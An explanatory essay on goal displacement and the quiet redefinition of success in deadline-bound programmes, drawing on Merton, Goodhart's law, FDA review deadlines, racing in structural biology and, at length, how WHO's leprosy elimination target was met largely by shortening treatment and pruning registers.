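# Goal displacement and the redefinition of success in research missions with deadlines

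## Missions with deadlines and how their goals can change

Goal displacement occurs when a means, or some measurable stand-in, replaces the outcome that an organization exists to bring about. The standard account concerns bureaucratic offices, where work continues from year to year with no planned end. Research and public health programmes that promise a result by a public date face a further difficulty, because someone must say on that date whether they have succeeded. As the date approaches, the people in charge may change what they work for, and they may separately change what they count as success.

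The World Health Organization (WHO) ran a campaign to eliminate leprosy by 2000, and in 2001 it announced that it had done so at the global level. This was correct by WHO's definition of elimination, which was fewer than one case per 10,000 people. WHO counted patients as cases only while they were taking leprosy drugs. But health services had registered 719,330 new patients in 2000, and according to *Leprosy elimination* (Lockwood, 2002), the rate of new cases had not fallen between 1985 and 1999 in the 27 countries where leprosy was most common.

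### The parts of a mission

A mission here is a funded programme with a stated aim and a public deadline for reaching it. The aim is the real-world outcome the mission is meant to bring about. The criterion is the stated test for judging whether the mission has succeeded. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the aim.

Suppose a government promises to end lead poisoning in children by 31 December 2035. The aim is to stop lead from damaging children's brains. Nobody can observe that directly across a whole country, so ministers adopt a criterion that, by the deadline, fewer than one in a hundred children under six will have more than a set amount of lead in their blood. Blood surveys are slow and expensive, so from month to month managers track a proxy, the number of lead water pipes that contractors have replaced. This proxy is good in a town where children take in lead from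 tap water, but poor where the lead comes from flaking paint.

The blood test is itself a kind of proxy, since the harm occurs in the brain. Most criteria rest on a proxy somewhere. In any mission, then, the proxy can fail to reflect the criterion, or the criterion can fail to reflect the aim. The leprosy campaign had the second problem, since the prevalence figure fell below the threshold while people were still catching the disease.

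### Goal displacement and goal succession

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of goal displacement in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, which he later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He was writing about ordinary officials, who had no deadline or numerical target. A large office works only if its staff behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and makes them more devoted to the rules than the work requires. Merton compared this to an engineer designing a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority also reward following the rules. In time, officials come to value the rule itself rather than its purpose, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They then apply the rule even in cases that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

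Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on a ship under the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition. The bureau had no authority to treat the expedition's base as American soil, because that would have meant taking a side in an international question. The residence rule presumably exists to test a person's attachment to the country, but the bureau counted against Balchen an absence that was strong evidence of his attachment.

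Nobody in this example is cheating. Merton thought that officials seldom see the problem fully because they have become attached to the rules, and he gave more weight to their pride in a craft they have mastered than to their vested interests. The staff of a mission can drift in the same way. After six years of digging, the managers of the lead programme are very good at replacing pipes. They employ plumbers, report the number of pipes replaced to the legislature, and have come to judge a year by that number. A proposal to turn to lead paint sounds to them like a distraction.

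Goal succession differs from goal displacement because the organization reaches its aim before taking up another. The usual example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio and which later took the name March of Dimes. On 12 April 1955 the foundation celebrated the success of Jonas Salk's vaccine. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled, in an oral history held by Columbia University, that the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, told the press that same day that mental health was the greatest problem facing Americans and that the foundation might turn to it. To Lasker's regret, it chose arthritis and birth defects instead.

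The sociologist David Sills had been studying the foundation's volunteers, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. The foundation had to face a question raised in e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*: what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job? An organization with offices, donors and thousands of practised helpers has strong reasons to find more work for them. This motive may look self-serving, but it does not make the result goal displacement. The two processes differ in whether the old aim is still unmet when the effort moves elsewhere, and the foundation had the vaccine it had paid for. It also made the change in public. A fund-raising sign in a photograph reproduced by VCU Libraries lists "birth defects, arthritis, and polio".

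Even this case does not fit the concept neatly. Americans were still catching polio in 1955 despite the effective vaccine, so the foundation had reached its aim only if that aim was a vaccine rather than the end of polio. When leaders leave a mission's aim vague at the start, they can later define it in whichever way is convenient.

### Goodhart's law

Merton's officials lose sight of their purpose through years of habit, but pressure to meet a numerical target can have a similar effect much faster. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets.

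At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

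Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and claims more. Goodhart spoke of a tendency, and he allowed that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships in any case. Any good record also owes something to luck, so a bank that picks the measure with the best past performance should expect some disappointment. Luck alone would have brought the chosen measures down to the level of the others, but Goodhart observed that they did worse. For missions, the law is best taken in a modest form: a measure tends to stop tracking the aim once people are rewarded for moving it. If the lead programme pays its contractors by the pipe, they will dig first where digging is cheap, and the number of pipes replaced will become a poorer guide to the lead in children's blood.

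Goodhart also made a much less quoted observation that the authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it. They may adjust their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation of the figure that they notice, so that they can claim a "success". The target therefore puts pressure on the people who measure the work as well as the people who do it.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Scorekeepers have most room where the words of the criterion are loose, and public health has several words for getting rid of a disease. An expert meeting in March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop, agreed on a set of definitions that Dowdle (1999), in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, laid out as a ladder:

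- Control means that deliberate efforts bring a disease down to a locally acceptable level. The efforts have to continue. Diarrhoeal diseases are the example.
- Elimination means that deliberate efforts bring new cases of a disease, or new infections, down to zero in a defined area. Work has to continue there too, since an infection can return from outside. Dowdle's examples include neonatal tetanus and measles.
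- Eradication means a permanent, worldwide reduction of an infection to zero, after which the work can stop. Smallpox is the example.

WHO uses a category that is not on the Dahlem ladder, elimination as a public health problem. Its *Generic framework for control, elimination and eradication of neglected tropical diseases* (2016) defines this as reaching measurable global targets that WHO sets for a particular disease, and the target need not be zero. Cervical cancer is an example, like leprosy. WHO's initiative aims for fewer than 4 cases per 100,000 women in every country. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* points out that the virus that causes the cancer can still circulate at that level.

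By the Dahlem definitions, a disease that continuing work holds below such a threshold is under control. A review of disease modelling, *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* (2015), makes this point and calls the current usage "somewhat corrupted". It attributes this usage to campaigns' need to build and maintain political will. Medley, Crump and Lockwood (2017), in *Interpreting data in policy & control*, offer much the same explanation for leprosy, qualified with "presumably", and add that public health cannot do without political impetus. This need is a real argument for the stronger word, since ministers and donors will pay more readily to end a disease than to keep it at an acceptable level indefinitely.

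Specialists saw early that the word "elimination" causes confusion. In June 1998 a small expert group met in Atlanta after a conference on the subject. According to CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, the group noted that "elimination" and "eradication" are synonyms in many languages, described the phrase "elimination as a public health problem" as "imaginative, but imprecise", and suggested that the profession consider giving up the word "elimination". WHO kept the word. In January 2006 *The Hindu*, an Indian newspaper, ran a headline saying that India had achieved its leprosy "eradication target". According to *From leprosy to ground zero*, the national prevalence had only dipped to 0.96 per 10,000.

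A programme can set a threshold above zero without lowering its standards. WHO's framework gives the example of intestinal worms that spread through soil. Light infections rarely cause disease, so a programme that aims to reduce heavy infections is targeting the ones that matter. Human rabies infection invariably leads to severe disease or death, so only complete prevention is adequate. Whether a threshold is honest depends on why people chose it and whether the term they use for it leads the public to think it means zero.

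The weaker claim is also checked less strictly. For eradication, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, sets up an international commission, which examines country after country until it can certify them all. Certification here means a formal finding, by a body outside the programme, that the criterion has been met. For elimination as a public health problem, WHO uses the milder term "validation". The country submits a file, and an ad hoc regional panel reviews it, visiting the country only if the panel asks to.

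### When the date will be missed

By 2033 the managers of the imaginary lead programme know they will miss their target of one child in a hundred. The survey figure has fallen from six in a hundred to four, and is still falling slowly. They and their minister have six possible responses, which they can combine.

| Response | In the lead programme | Open or quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit failure | The minister reports that four children in a hundred are still over the limit. | Open |
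| Move the date | The government keeps the test and sets a new date of 2040. | Almost always open, since everyone knows the old date |
| Change the criterion | "Fewer than one in a hundred" becomes "fewer than five in a hundred". | Either |
| Change the measurement | The health ministry counts a child as poisoned only while the child is under treatment. | Either, and the easiest to do quietly |
| Declare a stage complete | The minister announces that the last lead pipe has gone and that the country has kept its promise. | The announcement is public, but the substitution can be quiet |
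| Change the description of results | A fall from six to four becomes "the defeat of childhood lead poisoning". | Either; every figure may be true |

In an open revision, the programme announces and explains a change to the criterion or the date, and reports it beside the original. A quiet redefinition is a change to the criterion, or to how it is measured, that makes success easier to declare and that nobody announces as a change. If the ministry instead adopts a more sensitive blood test and finds more poisoned children, it has changed the measurement in a way that makes success harder to declare, and few people would suspect its motives.

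Changes in how a goal is measured are hard to spot because the wording of the goal stays the same. The programme's letterhead still says "fewer than one in a hundred" after the ministry has changed who is counted. A mission can also declare a stage complete, or describe its results more grandly, without changing the measurement. These responses draw attention away from the criterion for success, and they quietly redefine success when people start treating the finished stage or the grander description as the criterion without acknowledging the change.

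People can misunderstand a goal even when its definition is public. In 1991, the World Health Assembly put the threshold for eliminating leprosy in a footnote to a public resolution, as Fine notes in *Leprosy*. Yet Lockwood and Suneetha, in *Leprosy*, found that health planners and funders commonly took elimination to mean that no cases were left.

Goal displacement can happen without any redefinition of success. The lead programme's managers may spend a decade on pipes and neglect paint, leave the criterion unchanged, and report honestly in 2035 that they have missed it. Balchen's case was similar, since the bureau applied its rule exactly as written. Success can also be redefined without displacement. Doctors and inspectors may work for the children's health until the last day, while a press office decides to count only the children under treatment. An outsider can look for displacement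 in budgets and in how staff spend their time, and for redefinition by comparing successive versions of the criterion.

Declaring success can still change the work that follows. Once a minister has declared lead poisoning over, the treasury has little reason to keep paying inspectors. The 2015 modelling review likewise warns that when a disease is nearing its threshold, governments that respond to "elimination" by cutting back control will at best stall progress and at worst let the disease rebound.

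## Why an approaching deadline favours what is easy to measure

Anyone can tell whether a programme finished on time, but judging whether it did good work takes expertise and sometimes years of waiting. People working towards a public deadline are accountable for both finishing on time and doing good work, and they have limited time to divide between the two.

### Paying for one task out of two

Clauses that reward a builder for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, even though a late builder can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attributed the difference to what each customer can check. Commercial construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and cannot measure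 any of them.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a builder divides time between a measured task, finishing on time, and an unmeasured one, taking care. The builder minds only the total amount of work, and will willingly do some of it for a flat fee. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder can earn more by moving hours from care to speed, without working any longer, and so moves all of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless, so any bonus for speed ruins the job. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, under which the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

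Most tasks compete less completely than this. For a worker who does some of both, and whose measured task the employer can measure perfectly, the best rate of reward comes to

reward rate = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 15. If k is 0.5, the employer should pay 2.5 for something worth 10. If k is 0.8, the rate is −2, and the employer should discourage the measured task. A noisy measure further weakens the case for rewards if the worker dislikes risk. But if the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the reward should be larger than B₁. Much of the argument over a target is about k. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores think that drilling basic skills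 crowds out curiosity and creative thinking, while someone who thinks drilling makes those easier to teach should support paying for scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer can do better by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The managers of the imaginary lead programme could pay plumbers by the pipe and keep the paint inspectors on a salary.

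This does not explain why behaviour changes as a deadline approaches. In the model, pay rises linearly with the measured result, and the best contract of that kind keeps effort steady from start to finish. A mission's reward is closer to all-or-nothing, because a programme that meets its criterion a year late has still missed its deadline.

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, modelled this kind of reward. A regulator watches evidence about a new drug accumulate and approves the drug once its estimated value crosses a threshold. If the regulator earns a bonus for approving before a deadline, the threshold drops, then jumps back up once the deadline passes. With the lower threshold, the regulator approves some drugs it should have rejected. In the simulations, the rate of wrong approvals barely changed when the bonus was small but climbed steeply as the bonus rose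 from 11 units to 13, so a legislature that tried a modest bonus and saw no harm could learn very little about the effect of a larger one. The model assumes part of its result, because only approvals earn the bonus. If any timely decision earned it, the regulator could also collect it by rejecting drugs.

### Closing a gap from either end

Carpenter and Grimmer's regulator knowingly lowers its standard and raises it again afterwards, but standards can also fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Researchers in system dynamics, who study feedback in organizations, call this eroding or drifting goals. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* illustrates it with a nine o'clock meeting at which everyone turns up by ten past. Nobody objects, so nine o'clock comes to mean 9.15, and if the organizers openly moved the meeting to 9.15, it would probably start at 9.30.

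A gap between the goal and actual performance creates pressure. People can relieve it by raising performance, which takes money and time, or by lowering the goal, which works immediately.

Suppose performance stays at 60 against a goal of 100, and each year the managers lower the goal by a quarter of the remaining gap. The goal falls to 90 after one year, 82.5 after two and 76.9 after three. After ten years it is 62.3, so the programme reaches 96 percent of its goal, up from 60 percent, without having improved. The yearly reductions also get smaller (10 points, then 7.5, then 5.6), so each one looks modest compared with the one people have already accepted.

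However, performance need not stay at 60. *Drifting Goals* describes a company whose managers insist on a launch date but add no staff, so the staff cut corners to meet it. As their work gets worse, they also expect less of it. This narrows the gap between quality and the goal and removes the pressure to improve, so both can keep falling. People are slow to notice because quality varies widely from one project to the next while the goal moves only a little. The article gives familiar examples but no data, so it is best read as a description of what can happen, not of how often it does.

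A published criterion is harder to erode because somebody has to rewrite it. But a research programme also depends on many unpublished standards, such as how often to repeat an experiment or how sure to be before reporting a result, and a deadline puts pressure on those first.

### When a substitute pays

Managers may also drop the original criterion at one stroke and offer something else in its place. The following rule is only an illustration of when that would tempt them. Let R be the reward for success, p the chance of meeting the original criterion by the date, and q the chance that the public accepts a substitute. Let d be the chance that somebody exposes the substitution, and C the cost to the managers if that happens. Holding to the original criterion is worth pR on average, and substituting is worth qR − dC. The substitute therefore pays when

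pR < qR − dC

With R = 100, q = 0.8, d = 0.3 and C = 60, the right-hand side is 80 − 18 = 62, so the managers gain by switching once p falls below 0.62. If the chance of exposure, d, rises to 0.9, the right-hand side is 80 − 54 = 26, and they gain by switching only once p falls below 0.26.

As the deadline approaches, a programme still waiting for its result becomes less likely to meet its criterion in time. For example, a programme might have one problem left to solve before it can meet its criterion, with a 30 percent chance of solving it each year.

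| Years left | Chance of success by the date (p) | Does the substitute pay if d = 0.3? | Does it pay if d = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.76 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.66 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.51 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0.30 | Yes | No |

Under weak scrutiny the managers switch to a substitute with two years to go, when they still have a slightly better than even chance of keeping the original promise, whereas under strong scrutiny they keep trying into the last year. A programme that solves the problem is certain to keep its promise, but the chances of those that have not solved it fall as the deadline approaches, and only they have a reason to look for a substitute.

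Under this rule, managers who admit that they missed the target receive nothing. If they instead receive 30, perhaps because the funder renews part of the grant, holding to the original criterion is worth 30 + 70p. Even under weak scrutiny, they then switch only when p falls below about 0.46, which in the table happens one year before the deadline instead of two. A funder can therefore delay the switch by tolerating failure as well as by checking more closely.

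Two studies bear on the rule and seem at first to conflict. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, studied Texas school districts that exempted certain pupils from standardized exams in the hope of raising their pass rates. This kind of cheating was associated with scarce resources and extreme task demands, as one would expect if people turn to a substitute when they have little chance of succeeding honestly. But *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, reports that in an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), participants with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their performance than participants without one, especially when they had fallen just short.

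The difference may be due to the size of the lie. By the time participants reported their results, those who had missed the goal could no longer meet it honestly, so p was zero for all of them. Those who had missed narrowly needed only a small exaggeration, which is easier to believe and harder to catch, so in the rule's terms they had a higher q and a lower d. For missions, this would mean that managers are more likely to be tempted to adjust the figures after a narrow miss, while a programme that is far behind would need a different criterion altogether to claim success.

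### Drug reviews against the clock

The best field evidence on official deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the agency is supposed to finish nine in ten reviews by a set deadline. The deadline was initially 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, and the standard limit dropped to ten months after 1997.

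The agency's incentives closely match those in the multitask model. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that everybody can see a missed deadline, and that missing it put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain, badly measured and slow to appear, if it appears at all.

One study examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After a six-month review deadline was introduced for priority drugs, those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadline, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month under a 12-month limit,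 and in the tenth after the limit was cut to ten months. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would move the peak this way.

Deadlines may also have made the FDA faster overall, as intended. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency's drug-review staff nearly doubled between 1988 and 2002, and Carpenter and Grimmer acknowledge that the effects of the deadlines and the extra staff are almost impossible to separate.

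The claim that rushed approvals were also worse is much less certain. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted them in a letter to the journal, but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors and stood by the conclusion. The revised figures covered 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 and put their chance of a severe safety flag at 15 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

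The 2012 paper repeated the test on 337 drugs. Drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning on the label, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. In a reanalysis, *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 paper had omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After correcting for both, they found a link that was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 study, and had an interest in defending the FDA's record. But drug withdrawals are rare, so correcting a few entries can greatly change a ratio like 6.92. The pile-up of approvals before the deadline is well established, but the harm from it is still disputed.

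One objection to the safety finding is that reviewers may leave the hardest drugs until last. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this problem by looking at dates with no official force. They found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues knew of no rule that rewards regulators for their output by the end of December, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. They think reviewers like to finish pending work before a natural break.

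Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. The December drugs did not look more novel or complicated than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a lenient reviewer. The December surge was larger when a regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year, and the drugs in those larger surges had even worse safety records. This looks like regulators trying to catch up to a total they want to show, much as Goodhart said of authorities that set themselves a target.

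Even so, Cohen and colleagues note that if regulators are too cautious for most of the year, a hurried December may benefit patients by bringing some good drugs to market sooner, and the data do not measure those benefits. They also mention similar spikes elsewhere, including the year-end spending by US federal agencies that Liebman and Mahoney documented in 2017. Spending a budget before it lapses is a simpler case than approving a drug, because the amount spent is visible at once, while the value of the purchase may not be.

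### Racing to publish first

Scientists competing to publish a discovery face a deadline they don't know, because it arrives when a rival finishes. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this competition affects quality in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores. One score, which researchers cannot manipulate, measures how fine a level of detail the experimental data can resolve.

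Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone began work on it, using its known characteristics to predict later citations. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 percent. Scientists also finished work on them more than two months faster, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality.

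Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would make quality fall with importance even without racing. Controlling for complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of the structural genomics consortia, federally funded teams whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20 percent of the consortia's structures ever appeared in a journal, against more than 80 percent of everyone else's, so the consortia had less reason to fear a rival. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have fallen with importance just as steeply for these teams, and it did not. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

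Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This is expensive because improving a structure usually requires a whole new experiment. At $120,000 for a typical structure, Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Other cost assumptions widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Researchers who lose a race are penalised less than their hurry might suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

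In structural biology, quality is measured openly for every structure, but scientists still sacrificed it because credit goes to whoever finishes first. People can therefore neglect quality even when it is measured. If a mission's funding depends on meeting a deadline, publishing good data on the quality of its work solves only part of the problem.

### What hard goals do well

Despite these problems, a large body of experiments suggests that missions benefit from targets and dates. Over decades of research, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with a specific, difficult goal do better than people told to do their best. The result holds across hundreds of experiments, dozens of tasks and thousands of participants on four continents, and even Ordóñez and colleagues, among its best-known critics, accept it. According to Locke and Latham, performance rises with the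 difficulty of the goal so long as people are committed to it, are able to reach it and have no conflicting goals.

The usual explanation is that a specific goal concentrates attention and a hard one creates a gap that people work to close. The same forces appear in the multitask model and the eroding-goal loop. In one experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe, students proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained grammatical mistakes and glaring content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told specifically to fix the grammar or to fix the content. In another, participants chose stocks under targets for both quantity and quality. When both targets were hard, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity target.

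Locke and Latham addressed such problems in 2006, when they published a list of ten pitfalls of goal setting with a remedy for each. For dishonesty, for example, they proposed control systems, an ethical example from the chief executive and the dismissal of offenders regardless of how much revenue they brought in. *Goals Gone Wild* is partly a reply to that list. Ordóñez and colleagues object that many of the remedies are untested, that the harms are a predictable result of hard, specific goals rather than the work of a few bad employees, and that reviews by advocates of goal setting had left out the studies that found harm, including Schweitzer's.

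The critics' own case rests partly on stories of corporate disaster. Sears set its car mechanics a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Ford promised a car for 1970 that would weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done. These stories show that such things happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the firms that set equally hard goals and came to no harm.

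Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of work the experiments used. Ordóñez and colleagues observe that most goal-setting research concerns simple tasks with clear measures, such as solving anagrams, saving electricity or making sales. The only aim of an anagram task is to solve as many as possible, so effort to raise the count is unlikely to be misdirected. The advantage of hard goals can disappear on complex work that people are still learning to do. In a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning the job, and Locke and Latham themselves recommend learning goals in such cases. A research mission is more like the simulation than the anagram task, especially in its early years.

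Few of the people studied in this literature, though, could change the criterion they were judged by. An experimenter or a legislature set the target, so the researchers mostly observed haste, neglect and misreporting under a fixed criterion. The Texas districts come closest to quiet redefinition, since they changed who counted towards the pass rate. The leaders of a research mission, by contrast, often write the criterion themselves, help choose how to measure it and announce the result.

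An experiment usually ends within hours and an FDA review clock runs for six to twelve months, while a disease campaign may have ten years or more. Over ten years, outsiders have more chances to notice that an easier measure has replaced the original goal, which should discourage the change. But the minister who made the promise has probably left office by then, and the successor loses less by admitting failure but also gains less by keeping the original promise. No experiment on deadlines or goals has put participants in the successor's position.

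## Changing what is counted: the campaign to eliminate leprosy

WHO's member states set the target, WHO's leprosy unit in Geneva compiled annual figures from national programmes, and WHO announced the result. The wording of the target did not change between 1991 and 2000, but the number of people it covered depended on rules about treatment and registration that WHO and the national programmes could change.

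Leprosy is a bacterial infection of the skin and peripheral nerves. People lose feeling in their hands and feet, injure them without noticing, and may become disabled. Symptoms can take two to 20 years to appear. Since 1982 WHO has recommended multidrug therapy, a combination of antibiotics that kills the bacteria but does little for nerves already damaged. Patients with mild disease take the drugs for six months. The course for more extensive disease originally lasted 24 months and was later shortened to 12.

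### What the 1991 resolution fixed

The World Health Assembly's resolution of May 1991 set a deadline of 2000 for eliminating leprosy, and its footnote set the threshold at a prevalence below 1 per 10,000. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a disease at a given moment. In practice, according to *Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework*, the target meant fewer than 1 registered case per 10,000 of the global population. This count excluded people with undiagnosed leprosy and people whom the drugs had cured but who had lost the use of a hand.

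Medley and colleagues write that redefining elimination to mean "elimination as a public health problem" softened an ambitious goal. By Fine's account, both that phrase and the threshold date from 1991. A 1993 news brief in the Los Angeles Times, *$420-Million Drive to Halt Leprosy Planned*, already gave the goal as less than one case per 10,000 people. Any softening therefore happened when the Assembly wrote the resolution, nine years before anyone had to report on it, rather than through a WHO retreat as the deadline approached.

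The threshold had little science behind it. WHO chose it arbitrarily and with limited consultation, according to *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, an article on the lessons of earlier disease campaigns. The hope was that the disease would stop spreading below this level and gradually die out. Lockwood, Shetty and Penna (2014), in *Hazards of setting targets to eliminate disease*, point out that no mathematical modelling supported the number. South Africa's experience also counted against it, since the country had fallen below the threshold in the 1920s and was still finding new patients some 80 years later.

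### How shorter treatment lowers the count

Because patients stay on the register only while they take the drugs, the size of the register follows a simple rule:

registered patients ≈ new patients per year × average years of treatment

Suppose a country of 500 million people diagnoses 50,000 new patients every year.

| Length of treatment | Patients on the register | Prevalence per 10,000 people |
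|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100,000 | 2 |
| 12 months | 50,000 | 1 |
| 6 months | 25,000 | 0.5 |

Prevalence falls by three quarters from the top row to the bottom, although the same number of people develop leprosy each year. Real registers include patients on both short and long courses of treatment. If half of the 50,000 patients are treated for six months and the other half for 24, prevalence is 1.25. Cutting the longer course to 12 months lowers it to 0.75, which is low enough for the country to count as having eliminated leprosy as a public health problem.

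The world figures for 2000 fit the same rule. With about 6.1 billion people alive, the threshold allowed roughly 610,000 registered patients. *Elimination of Leprosy as a public health problem by 2000 AD* (Nsagha, Bamgboye and colleagues, 2011) gives the total as just under 600,000. There were 719,330 new patients that year, so the average patient spent about ten months on the register. If the average had been a full year, the register would have held about 720,000 people and the campaign would have missed its target.

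### Other ways off the register

Some patients with a single skin patch received one dose of three antibiotics instead of a six-month course. Lockwood and Suneetha note that these patients never appeared in the prevalence figures.

Programmes also counted only the patients on the register on 31 December. The choice of date makes little difference if new patients arrive evenly through the year, but programmes found many of them through mass searches. A house-to-house search that finds 10,000 people who need six months of treatment adds all of them to the December count if it takes place in October, but none if it takes place in January.

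Many registers still listed people who had finished treatment or stopped coming for it, and programmes removed their names. This made the registers more accurate, but it could lower prevalence only once, and the drop did not show how many people were catching the disease. Meima, Smith and colleagues (2004) concluded in *The future incidence of leprosy* that the world met the target largely by shortening treatment and removing these names.

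Measuring prevalence against the world's population also made the target easier to reach. Leprosy is concentrated in a few countries, and a world average spreads their patients over billions of people who have almost no risk of catching it. In 2000, 24 countries were still above the threshold. But Lockwood and colleagues describe the original target as a global one, so WHO did not introduce the world average late in the campaign.

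Few of these changes were secret, but Fine complained that no information was available on how each country had changed the way it searched for, classified and registered patients. Some countries had kept patients on treatment for longer than WHO advised, which raised their figures. Without a record of the changes, an outsider cannot infer the amount of disease in a country from its prevalence figures. Fine concluded that the campaign had in effect made it impossible to monitor what had happened.

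### Whether leprosy was declining

New cases per year are a better guide than prevalence because they do not depend on the length of treatment. *The Global Campaign to Eliminate Leprosy* (Rinaldi, 2005) reports that health services found 560,646 new patients in 1994, 804,357 in 1998 and 513,798 in 2003. But this count also rises when health workers search harder and falls when they stop.

Meima and colleagues used a computer model to separate the effect of finding patients sooner from changes in how many people fell ill. In 14 countries with many patients, the rate of new diagnoses rose from 1.3 per 10,000 people in 1985 to 2.3 in 1998. The model assumed that the average delay between first symptoms and diagnosis fell from six years in 1990 to two years by 1998, after the elimination campaigns. In most versions of the model, this shorter delay raised the number of diagnoses even though the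 number of people falling ill was steady or slowly declining. The model projected that the number falling ill would drop by 2 to 12 percent a year after 2000. The campaign may therefore have slowed the spread of leprosy, although nobody could have seen this in the raw counts.

Meima and colleagues also modelled what would happen if programmes relaxed after 2005 and the average delay in diagnosis returned to four years. New diagnoses at first fell considerably, because health workers found patients later and some mild cases healed before anyone saw them. Meanwhile the disease spread more, since untreated patients had longer to infect others. For some years, then, a programme that had relaxed its efforts would report figures much like those of one that was successfully reducing leprosy.

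### India

From 1998, India ran five mass campaigns that found a million new leprosy patients. These patients went on the register, and in 2000 the country's prevalence was 5.2 per 10,000, according to Lockwood and colleagues. WHO set a new deadline of 2005 for the countries still above the threshold and called the effort the "final push". WHO made the change openly, and the new test was in one respect stricter, because each country now had to meet the threshold on its own, not as part of a world average. It also put the pressure on a handful of national programmes.

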